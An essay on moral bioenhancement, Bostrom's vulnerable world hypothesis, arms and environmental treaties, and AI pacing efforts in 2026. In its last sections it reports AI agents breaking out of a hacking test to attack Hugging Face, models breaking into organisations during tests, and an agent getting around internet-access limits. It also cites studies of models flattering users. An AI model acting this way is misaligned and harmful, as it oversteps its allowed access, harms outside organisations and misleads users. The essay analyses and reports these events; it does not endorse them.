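Persson and Savulescu argue that human moral psychology evolved for life in groups small enough for everyone to know each other, with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings and the near future. People lived this way for most of the species' existence, so they tend to care about relatives and neighbours, distrust outsiders and neglect distant consequences. Persson and Savulescu think moral teaching has achieved little since Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates, compared with the progress of technology. More knowledge would not be enough either, because people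 often know what is right and fail to do it.

Some of Persson and Savulescu's own evidence suggests that people can improve without biological help. They quote Pinker's estimate that if the wars of the twentieth century had killed as large a share of the population as wars in a typical tribal society, two billion people would have died instead of 100 million. Some anthropologists dispute the tribal figures, but if they are right, the share of people killed in war fell twentyfold. Persson and Savulescu reply that one outbreak of violence could now be enough to end all life. That danger is a reason to want people to improve faster, but it isn't evidence that drugs would work better than whatever caused the earlier decline.

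Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They think both are partly biological, because identical twins resemble each other in their sense of fairness, and because women seem on average more empathetic and less violent than men. They suggest using biomedical methods to make men in general more like the most empathetic and least aggressive men. The treatments would supplement moral education. In 2008, they wrote that safe and effective treatments should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water, because the people who most need them are the least likely to want them. They later stopped taking a firm position on compulsion.

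### What the drugs have done so far

Much of the early excitement was about oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues had students in Zurich play a game in which one player could entrust money to a stranger. The researchers tripled the money, and the stranger could return some of it or keep it all. Of the 29 players who had inhaled oxytocin, 13 handed over everything they could, compared with 6 of the 29 who had inhaled a placebo. In 2020, a team that included one of the original researchers reported no overall effect on trust when they repeated the test with 677 people.

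Even if oxytocin does change people's motives, it might not make the world safer. In 2011, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues asked Dutch men whether they would sacrifice one person to save five. Men who had inhaled oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice someone with a Dutch name than someone with an Arab or German name, while those on a placebo treated the names much the same. The study was small, but if the result holds up, oxytocin strengthens the favouritism that Persson and Savulescu want to overcome.

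Drugs that affect serotonin, a chemical that carries signals in the brain, have had more encouraging results. In a 2015 study by Molly Crockett and colleagues, volunteers could earn money by letting the researchers give painful electric shocks to a stranger. On a placebo, they gave up about 44 pence to spare the stranger each shock. After one dose of the antidepressant citalopram, they gave up about 73 pence. But in an earlier experiment by Crockett's team, the drug also made people less willing to approve of killing one person to save several, and more willing to accept an unfair split of money when rejecting it would have left both players with nothing. A utilitarian might think the first change made their judgement worse. The second could be a disadvantage too, because someone has to be willing to punish countries that cheat on a treaty, even at a loss to themselves.

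The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes a more general criticism in *Better Living Through Chemistry* (2014), arguing that calling such effects "moral enhancement" assumes a disputed account of what acting morally is. By the same standard, he says, alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana can make people more moral. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, reply that effective moral bioenhancement requires moral reasoning rather than replacing it. On this view, a drug could help people act on a judgement they still had to reach by thinking. Such a drug would be worth having, but the experiments with oxytocin and citalopram have not shown that either works this way. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* likewise concludes that brain stimulation would probably alter only some kinds of moral decision.

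The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks partial effects like these are dangerous. He accepts in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous* (2015) that a treatment would do good if it gave everyone the outlook of a committed environmentalist such as Rachel Carson, but he doubts that any pill could produce better moral judgements directly. A pill might, for example, strengthen sympathy without strengthening the sense of fairness that keeps it in check. He therefore thinks serious attempts to improve motivation will almost inevitably make people morally worse in some respects. Persson and Savulescu admit the risks but say that drugs to improve intelligence, which Harris supports, are risky too. That reply works against Harris, but it doesn't answer Agar because it doesn't explain how doctors would keep the different parts of moral judgement in balance.

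### Freedom and the god machine

Harris's main objection concerns freedom, which he thinks lies in being able to choose whether to do what we know is good. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says he gave people this freedom, making them "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that if a treatment made wrongdoing impossible, people would lose this valuable freedom, and doing right would no longer be a virtue.

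Persson and Savulescu reply that their proposal leaves freedom intact on either main view of free will. If people can be free even when earlier causes determine everything they do, a treatment merely changes some of those causes. If freedom requires choices that nothing determines, the treatment can influence people but cannot fully control them. A morally enhanced person would be like an ordinary good person who could not bring herself to torture a child, and few would call her unfree. Another reply to Harris, *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, points out that Milton's line implies only that people are capable of being good, so they may still need help to resist temptation.

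This defence is convincing for adults who choose a treatment to help them live by their own values. It is less convincing for children, whose parents would select their genes. Coyne (2018) writes in *An Unfit Future* that Persson and Savulescu thought such children were unlikely to regret the treatment, since they might have become criminals without it. Coyne calls this speculation outlandish.

The defence also fails for what Savulescu and Persson call the God Machine, an imaginary computer that would detect anyone's decision to commit an atrocity and remove it before the person could act. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes that, under one common definition, restricting what people can do is not moral enhancement, because it may leave their motives as bad as before. Persson and Savulescu argue that the machine would leave people extensive freedom, and that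 preventing harm to victims would justify losing the rest. Their argument is hard to dispute if the decision is to release a plague. But whoever ran the machine would decide what counts as an atrocity, and a government might include rebellion.

### Who would design the cure

Anyone who designed such a treatment would face the same problem as Russell's physiologists, who needed their own injection of benevolence first. If people are too immature to have nuclear weapons, they may also be too immature to have a technology that alters everyone's motives. A government could mistake obedience for morality, or exempt its own soldiers because kinder troops would be at a disadvantage against an untreated army. In another paper, Sparrow warned that even a bogus science of moral enhancement could help authoritarians justify their rule by claiming that some people are biologically more moral than others.

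Imperfect people sometimes improve themselves. An alcoholic can pour away the drink while sober, and parents who smoke can teach their children not to. These remedies work because people can begin with a small change, see what happens and stop if it goes wrong. A compulsory worldwide treatment would offer fewer chances to correct mistakes. It would also require governments to trust one another enough to treat their populations at the same time, but a lack of such trust is one of the problems the treatment is supposed to solve.

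In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2016) try to avoid tyranny by making the treatment voluntary. They think humanity might otherwise have to choose between extinction and a totalitarian state that watches everyone. They want treatments that would help people think about the long term and respect one another's freedom, and they hope these will eventually produce "post-persons" who reliably do what they believe is right.

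People planning mass murder would be among the least likely to volunteer for treatment. Rakić and Ćirković argue that if post-persons ever judged it right to wipe out ordinary humans, the humans would have a duty to accept that judgement, because post-persons are by definition better judges of morality. But this definition does not show that any real treatment has produced such judges, and a mistake about that could cause the extinction the treatment was meant to prevent.

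More people volunteering would not necessarily help. *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* (2017), by the philosopher Émile Torres, argues that the treatment could make some malicious people less dangerous and others more so. For example, someone who believes that life contains more suffering than happiness might want to end all life out of compassion, and more compassion could strengthen that wish. Popper similarly argued that many followers of Hitler and Stalin acted out of moral enthusiasm. Torres concludes that moral bioenhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public, which would rule out the voluntary programme that Rakić and Ćirković want.

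Coyne draws on Hans Jonas to argue that Persson and Savulescu also misunderstand ecological harm. They tend to describe technology as a tool that bad or careless people misuse, but much environmental damage comes from using it as intended. Someone who buys food may contribute to pollution in another country and to waste that will outlast her, without seeing either. More concern for distant people might lead her to buy less or vote for stricter laws, which is roughly what Persson and Savulescu hope for. But she would still depend on the farms, roads and power stations her society has already built.

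The philosopher Michael Hauskeller objects that the need for moral improvement does not show that a biological remedy is possible, just as a patient's need for a cure does not mean that one exists. Persson and Savulescu concede that developing the treatments will take time, "quite possibly too much time", and say only that the danger is serious enough to justify looking for any method that might work. This is a reasonable argument for funding some research, but it gives no reason to expect the research to succeed in time.

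Persson and Savulescu warned that making people more intelligent would speed up the invention of weapons as well as cures. Gordon and Ragonese reply in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that holding back cognitive enhancement would also hold back the science needed for moral enhancement. Fenton (2010) also responds to the warning in *The perils of failing to enhance*. Persson and Savulescu deny ever recommending a halt to cognitive enhancement and say that scientists should pursue both kinds.

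### AI as a moral adviser

In 2024, Savulescu, Alberto Giubilini and colleagues described a milder proposal, a personal AI adviser called iSAGE. This language model would be trained on a person's own writing and past decisions, and would help that person notice when they were about to act against their values. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers had earlier suggested an AI assistant that would question its users, as Socrates did, and leave them to find the answers.

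More recent proposals aim to improve society as a whole. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) for speeding up the development of AI that helps people forecast, reason and reach agreements. Anthropic wrote in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 that it hopes AI can help civilisation become wiser and more compassionate.

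An AI adviser avoids some of the problems with drugs, because it gives reasons that users can reject, and they can stop using it at any time. People also seem willing to listen to one. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice as slightly more trustworthy and thoughtful than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist".

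Language models can give advice that seems thoughtful but isn't good. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found in 2025 that several models were more biased than people towards doing nothing, and sometimes reversed their advice when the researchers reworded a question. Newer models may do better on such tests, but flattery may be harder to eliminate because users like it. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that year that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers more highly. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to sell them a flattering model, even if it makes them behave worse.

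An honest AI adviser could still help a head of government who wants to avoid a war and is willing to hear objections. It would do much less to stop someone who wants to kill everybody, because that person could ignore it or use a different model.

### The urn of inventions

The danger from such people is central to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck, not caution. He adds that no ball can be put back, because a technology cannot be un-invented.

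To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagines a different history of nuclear physics, in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might try to keep the easier method secret, but other physicists would eventually discover it too, and warning them would spread the idea. A government could close physics departments or confiscate batteries and glass, but some people would already have hidden supplies. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, and the authorities use informants, raids and summary executions to enforce a ban on the materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with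 nuclear weapons until nobody can make any more.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough away from its present state, which Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this state, governments cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from carrying out a terrible crime, the world has no dependable way of making states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have a wide range of motives. Many act mainly in their own interests, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

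He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so a vulnerable world does not necessarily face an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom describes four ways a technology could make the world vulnerable, and better motives would help with some much more than with others.

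| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | How much better motives would help |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | So many people can cause mass destruction that some of them do | Very little, unless almost nobody wants to |
| Safe first strike | A few powerful states have strong reasons to attack first | A lot, if they become less hostile |
| Worse global warming | Billions of people each do a little damage for their own benefit | Somewhat, if the benefit to each is small |
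| Surprising strangelets | A technology contains a disastrous danger that nobody noticed | Hardly at all |

The safe first strike resembles the race between two states, where both held back when each cared enough about the other. If only a few governments have the dangerous weapons, a change of attitude in those governments could prevent catastrophe. Bostrom notes that nobody would worry much about a first strike if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

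Changing the behaviour of billions of people is harder. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half the population. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2%, civilisation would be safe from such actions that save people between 1% and 2%, but still in danger from any that save more.

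### How few people it takes

Moral improvement would help least in the easy nukes example. But a weapon that was harder to make than Szilard's imaginary bomb could be just as dangerous if it did more damage. Bostrom imagines a pathogen that five people with moderate skills could make in a year, and that would kill billions after a single release. He thinks civilisation would probably not survive more than a few years in such a world, and notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain biological weapons.

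To see why, suppose that one person in ten million would release such a pathogen. In a world of 8 billion people, that is 800. If each has a 1% chance of succeeding in any year, independently of the others, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99^800 ≈ 99.97%

If moral improvement reduces the number of willing people tenfold, 80 remain, and the yearly chance is still about 55%. A hundredfold improvement leaves 8 people and a yearly chance of about 8%. Even then, if the number stays at 8, the chance of a disaster within a century is

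1 − 0.99^(8 × 100) ≈ 99.97%

which is the same as the chance in a single year before anyone improved. To keep the risk over a century down to 10%, the number of willing people would have to average about 0.1. In other words, there could be one such person in the world only about a tenth of the time.

The 1% chance of success is far higher than the historical record supports. Nobody has caused a disaster of this kind in the 81 years since 1945, so by the rule of three the yearly chance has probably been below about 4%. If 800 people were willing throughout that time, each had less than about a 1 in 20,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. Technology would have to make success more than 200 times as likely for the illustration to come true. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that this is happening. He says he has seen no data showing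 that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, computers or anything else. The attacks of 11 September 2001 are still the deadliest by any terrorist group. But past attacks would give little warning of a sudden breakthrough in biology.

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only about 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Cutting a group of 1,000 to 500 would prevent the disaster if devastation required 700 attackers, but would make no difference if one attacker could kill everyone. Bostrom treats each tenfold range, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100, as about equally likely to contain the required number. Halving the group helps only if that number lies between half the group's original size and its full size, which is about 30% of one tenfold range on a logarithmic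 scale. This removes about 10% of the risk if there are three such ranges, and about 5% if there are six.

Better motives could reduce risk more while a technology is still hard to use. Bostrom suggests that if only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can make a pathogen, employers can screen them more carefully until other protections are ready. But screening can fail. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory.

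### Watching everyone

Better motives would offer only partial protection, so Bostrom considers two stronger remedies: extremely effective policing within countries and a global authority that could make states cooperate. He also favours developing protective technologies before dangerous ones where possible, but thinks this would not be enough if destruction remained easier than defence.

Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses what they do. If the AI detects something suspicious, an officer watches the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of the world's economic output.

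Such a system would have to be almost perfect. If it stopped 99% of the otherwise successful attacks in the illustration, the yearly risk would still be about 8%, the same as after a hundredfold moral improvement. If it stopped 99.99%, the risk would be about 8% over a century.

The system would also have to pick out 800 potential attackers from 8 billion people. If it wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag 8 million innocent people, or 10,000 for each real attacker. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. To stay within that ratio, the system could wrongly flag no more than one person in 100,000.

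The greater objection is that a system able to stop nearly every plot could also stop nearly every rebellion. Bostrom acknowledges that it could help despots stay in power and let an intolerant majority persecute people with unusual views. A world government could be worse still, because if a harmful ideology took it over, there might be no other country left to show a better way. A permanent global tyranny might itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's earlier definition. Rakić and Ćirković add that modern surveillance could make a totalitarian state much more stable than those of the past.

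The case for more surveillance is also weaker when the threat comes from states rather than terrorists. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and influencing their own citizens. More surveillance at home might make it easier to carry out inspections under a disarmament treaty, but it could equally give a government more power to fight.

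Bostrom considers it an open question whether the world is vulnerable, though he thinks nobody can be confident that it isn't. He gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government, and says he left out most of the arguments against them because people already know them well. But he argues that waiting for a clear threat could be fatal, since building a surveillance system would take years and a dangerous discovery might spread in days. As a compromise, he considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but he admits that its existence would make oppression more likely.

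Hanson cites the legal saying "bad cases make bad law" to warn that planning around unlikely extremes may produce bad policy. That is a good reason not to build the Panopticon now, when nobody has found a weapon that would justify it, but a weaker reason to reject narrower measures. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that fewer people would have their own machines for making it. This would affect far fewer people than the Panopticon and still make the most dangerous projects harder.

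### When nobody wants a disaster

Harris pointed out that people can cause a catastrophe through incompetence as well as wickedness, and Persson and Savulescu agreed. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. They expected a blast equivalent to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it reached 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add nothing to it. Radioactive fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Greater kindness might have led the scientists to refuse to build the bomb, but it would not have corrected their assumption about the lithium.

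False information can be just as dangerous. In 1962, American ships dropped small practice charges around the submarine B-59 to tell it to surface. The United States had sent Moscow an explanation of the signal, but it never reached the crew. Even a captain who wasn't unusually cruel could consider firing his nuclear torpedo, since officers on both sides had trained to fight back when attacked. Accounts of the incident differ in some details, but Arkhipov is remembered for persuading the captain to surface instead. His restraint mattered, and so did his judgement that the explosions might not be an attack.

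On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the computers reported that the United States had launched a missile. They soon reported four more. Tension was already high, because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people aboard. Petrov's job was to pass warnings to his superiors, who could advise the Soviet leaders on whether to retaliate.

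Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm, although he later said he had thought the odds that it was real were about even. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also did not fully trust the warning system, which was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Russian officials have since said that the leadership would have needed confirmation from several sources before launching, so Petrov may not have prevented a war single-handedly. But a warning from him would have left his superiors with only minutes to decide whether it was real.

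A simple calculation shows why the alarm was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an American attack on any given night, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the system reports one by mistake. Even if the system detects every real attack, the chance that a given alarm is real is only

0.00001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%

An officer who did not know how often the system failed might have passed on the warning because he cared deeply about his country. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not keeping his logbook up to date during the alarm.

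## Whether institutions can keep up, and whether technology can wait

The Soviet Union had already begun to rely on its warning satellites when it learned that sunlight could cause false alarms. The British scholar David Collingridge thought new technologies often cause this kind of trouble. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that nobody can predict a technology's harmful effects while it is new and easy to change, and that by the time people discover the harm, too much depends on the technology for anyone to control it easily. He called this the "dilemma of control", according to *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018).

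### Why rules arrive late

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are an example of the Collingridge dilemma. Chemists developed them in 1928 for use in refrigerators because, unlike earlier coolants, they didn't poison people or catch fire. Nobody then had any reason to ask what they would do to the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift up to the ozone layer, break apart in the sunlight and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. By then manufacturers worldwide were using them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam.

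Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that they could change cheaply if something went wrong. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem because he believed, like Popper, that people learn mainly by finding their mistakes. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling draw on his work to ask how innovators could become more accountable. Collingridge's advice suits refrigerators better than engineered pathogens. Nobody can recall a pathogen after its release, so people have to decide how to handle such dangers early, when they know least about them.

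Even when the harm is clear, lawmakers may be too slow. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, calls this the pacing problem. He argues that technology is speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some rules are out of date and some new technologies have no rules. Societies can respond by slowing the technology or by making their laws easier to adapt.

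The European Union's AI Act has struggled to keep up with the technology from the start. The European Commission's April 2021 draft barely covered general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on many subjects. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, lawmakers had to add rules for such models. The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules only in August 2026, more than five years after its proposal. It can now demand information from companies, order them to withdraw a model and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or later.

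According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, governments have managed technological risks better when people understood how the harm would happen, when engineers and officials could build precautions into equipment and routines, or when the danger came from research not yet in wider use. In 1974, for example, leading biologists paused some experiments in genetic engineering, and agreed on safety rules the following year. Governments have done worse with newly discovered kinds of harm, risks that depend on how people react to an invention, and broad, vaguely defined capabilities, and AI involves all three.

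### Nuclear weapons

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and 12,187 in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). That is a fall of 83% in 40 years, or a little over 4% a year on average.

Moral conviction helped to start the decline in the number of nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan hated the idea of nuclear war, and in 1985 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared that such a war cannot be won and must never be fought. But neither government relied on the other's conscience, and their 1987 treaty abolishing medium-range missiles allowed each side to inspect the other's bases. Later treaties extended the inspections. The end of the Cold War then removed much of the reason for having so many weapons.

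The last of these treaties, New START, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists urged both governments to keep to the limits and exchange data as a sign of good faith. The treaty expired the following month, and the two governments have not agreed on a successor.

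Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the number of nuclear warheads available for use rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745. The total number of warheads is still falling slightly because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones, but SIPRI expects it to rise in the coming years. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country and now has about 620 warheads. Britain and France no longer want to publish the size of their arsenals, which will make any future agreement harder to check.

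The cuts have also reduced the danger by less than 83%. Xia and colleagues simulated a war in which the United States and Russia used about 4,400 warheads. The world still has more than twice that number ready for use or in storage. Fewer weapons mean fewer chances of an accident, but governments would have to cut much further before a large war could no longer cause a global famine.

### The ozone layer

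Governments dealt with CFCs much faster. They signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning and two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. At first, the treaty only required rich countries to halve their production. As substitutes improved, governments tightened the treaty, and rich countries had ended almost all CFC production by 1996. Every country has since joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

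The treaty required very little sacrifice. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would cost the United States 21 billion dollars and yield 3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the United States would have gained 1,373 billion. It therefore had no reason to race, unlike the two selfish states choosing whether to build a weapon. Poorer countries had less to gain, so richer ones paid for much of their switch to substitutes. The treaty also banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which made refusing to join expensive.

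Scientists could also detect violations by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell again. This system did not require every factory owner to care whether people elsewhere got skin cancer.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention went further than the nuclear treaties by banning a whole class of weapons. Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969. Many people found such weapons repugnant, but renouncing them also served American interests. Nixon's advisers doubted that they would be reliable in battle, and a superpower with nuclear weapons had little to gain from a cheap method of mass killing that weaker countries could copy.

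The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any system of inspections. The Soviet Union had helped draft it, yet secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until tens of thousands of people were working on anthrax, smallpox, plague and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist in it defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

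The Biological Weapons Convention is a clear case of a moral rule failing because nobody could check whether governments were following it. Diplomats tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors might expose commercial and defence secrets without catching violators. The concern about missing violators had some merit, since a tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax. But without inspections, countries have to rely on spies and defectors to detect violations, and governments that follow the rule have no good way to prove it.

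### The climate

Climate agreements have had to change the behaviour of far more people than the other three. Governments signed the first one in 1992. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and sets no penalty for missing it.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reported in October 2026 that the world was heading for 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) puts warming at 2.6°C if governments keep their latest pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their long-term net-zero promises. Emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes, too close to the 2024 figure for UNEP to tell whether they were falling.

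The safest path that UNEP still considers possible would require the world to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Current pledges would cut them by 11–15%, at most a third of that. Even on that path, people would later have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. Machines capturing it at their 2024 rate would take 32 million years. Forests remove far more than machines do, but they can burn and release it again.

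Projected warming if governments meet their pledges is higher than it was a year earlier, when PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) put it at 2.3–2.5°C. In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, one of the UNEP report's authors said the main reasons were the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and upward revisions to past emissions. The withdrawal also made governments appear closer to keeping their promises. Mail & Guardian reports that the gap between pledges and policies narrowed largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge.

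The world has made some progress on climate change. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts predicted, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), and climate policies have had real effects on emissions. Moral concern contributed to those policies, but people who choose solar panels because they are the cheapest source of electricity don't need to care about later generations.

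| Agreement | What it restrained | How fast | What kept governments to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear treaties | Numbers and types of weapons | 83% fewer warheads in 40 years, now stalling | Self-interest and inspections, with some moral conviction |
| Montreal Protocol | Chemicals that destroy ozone | 13 years from warning to treaty, then 9 to end most production in rich countries | Self-interest, substitutes, trade penalties and measurements of the air |
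| Biological Weapons Convention | All biological weapons | In force within 6 years of Nixon's decision, but the Soviet Union cheated for at least 14 more | Moral conviction and doubts about the weapons' usefulness, without inspections |
| Climate agreements | Greenhouse gas emissions | Still near record levels after 34 years | Mostly self-interest, as clean energy became cheaper |

Moral conviction often helped to start negotiations, but restraint lasted best when cheating was easy to detect and countries gave up little by complying. These four cases are too few to prove a rule, and they differ in many other ways, but they suggest that institutions can sometimes keep up without a great improvement in human character. Success can also be temporary, as it was with the nuclear treaties, which lapsed when relations between the two governments got worse.

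### AI companies try to slow down

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, just as a few dozen made most of the world's CFCs. But AI has no harmless substitute, and it is improving much faster than governments usually negotiate. In 2026 several companies tried to slow down before any treaty required them to.

In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The same month, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies paused some of their training. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car.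 Drivers have to obey the flag, but Siegler noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement.

In January, Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable, but in September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons for the change. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and this process, called recursive self-improvement, might advance too fast for people to control. The Hugging Face attack had also shown agents pursuing targets that nobody had given them. The attack did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over computers across the whole internet.

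Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can now observe the dangerous behaviour directly, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, AI offers a partial escape from the Collingridge dilemma, because its makers have seen a serious warning before a disaster. But the technology is already hard to give up. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised 81.3 billion dollars when it sold shares to the public in November, the most any company has raised that way.

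Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Second, companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, the United States would seek an agreement with China. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Cheng (2026) warned in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

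Later that month, OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the company says the suspension put it at a real disadvantage against competitors, and that a company slowing down alone cannot know whether its rivals are doing the same. The two states in the weapons race had this problem too. Evaluators inside each company could solve it, much as inspectors did for missiles, but only if every important company let them in and they could report what they found.

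### What governments did

The American government has mostly sought companies' cooperation rather than compelling them. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes an order President Trump signed in June that aimed to reduce burdensome regulation of AI and to work "collaboratively with the private sector". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The EU can fine companies under its AI Act, but the leading American companies make most of their decisions outside the EU.

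The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on the technology. A similar hotline between Washington and Moscow was one of the first results of the Cuban Missile Crisis. It opened in 1963, nine years before the two governments first limited their nuclear missiles and 24 years before they agreed to abolish any. A hotline can prevent misunderstandings, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. If AI diplomacy takes as long as nuclear diplomacy did, the first real limits on AI will arrive in the 2030s.

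In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for American legislation, although he still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, under his proposal, regulators could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company that trained a much more capable model would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work.

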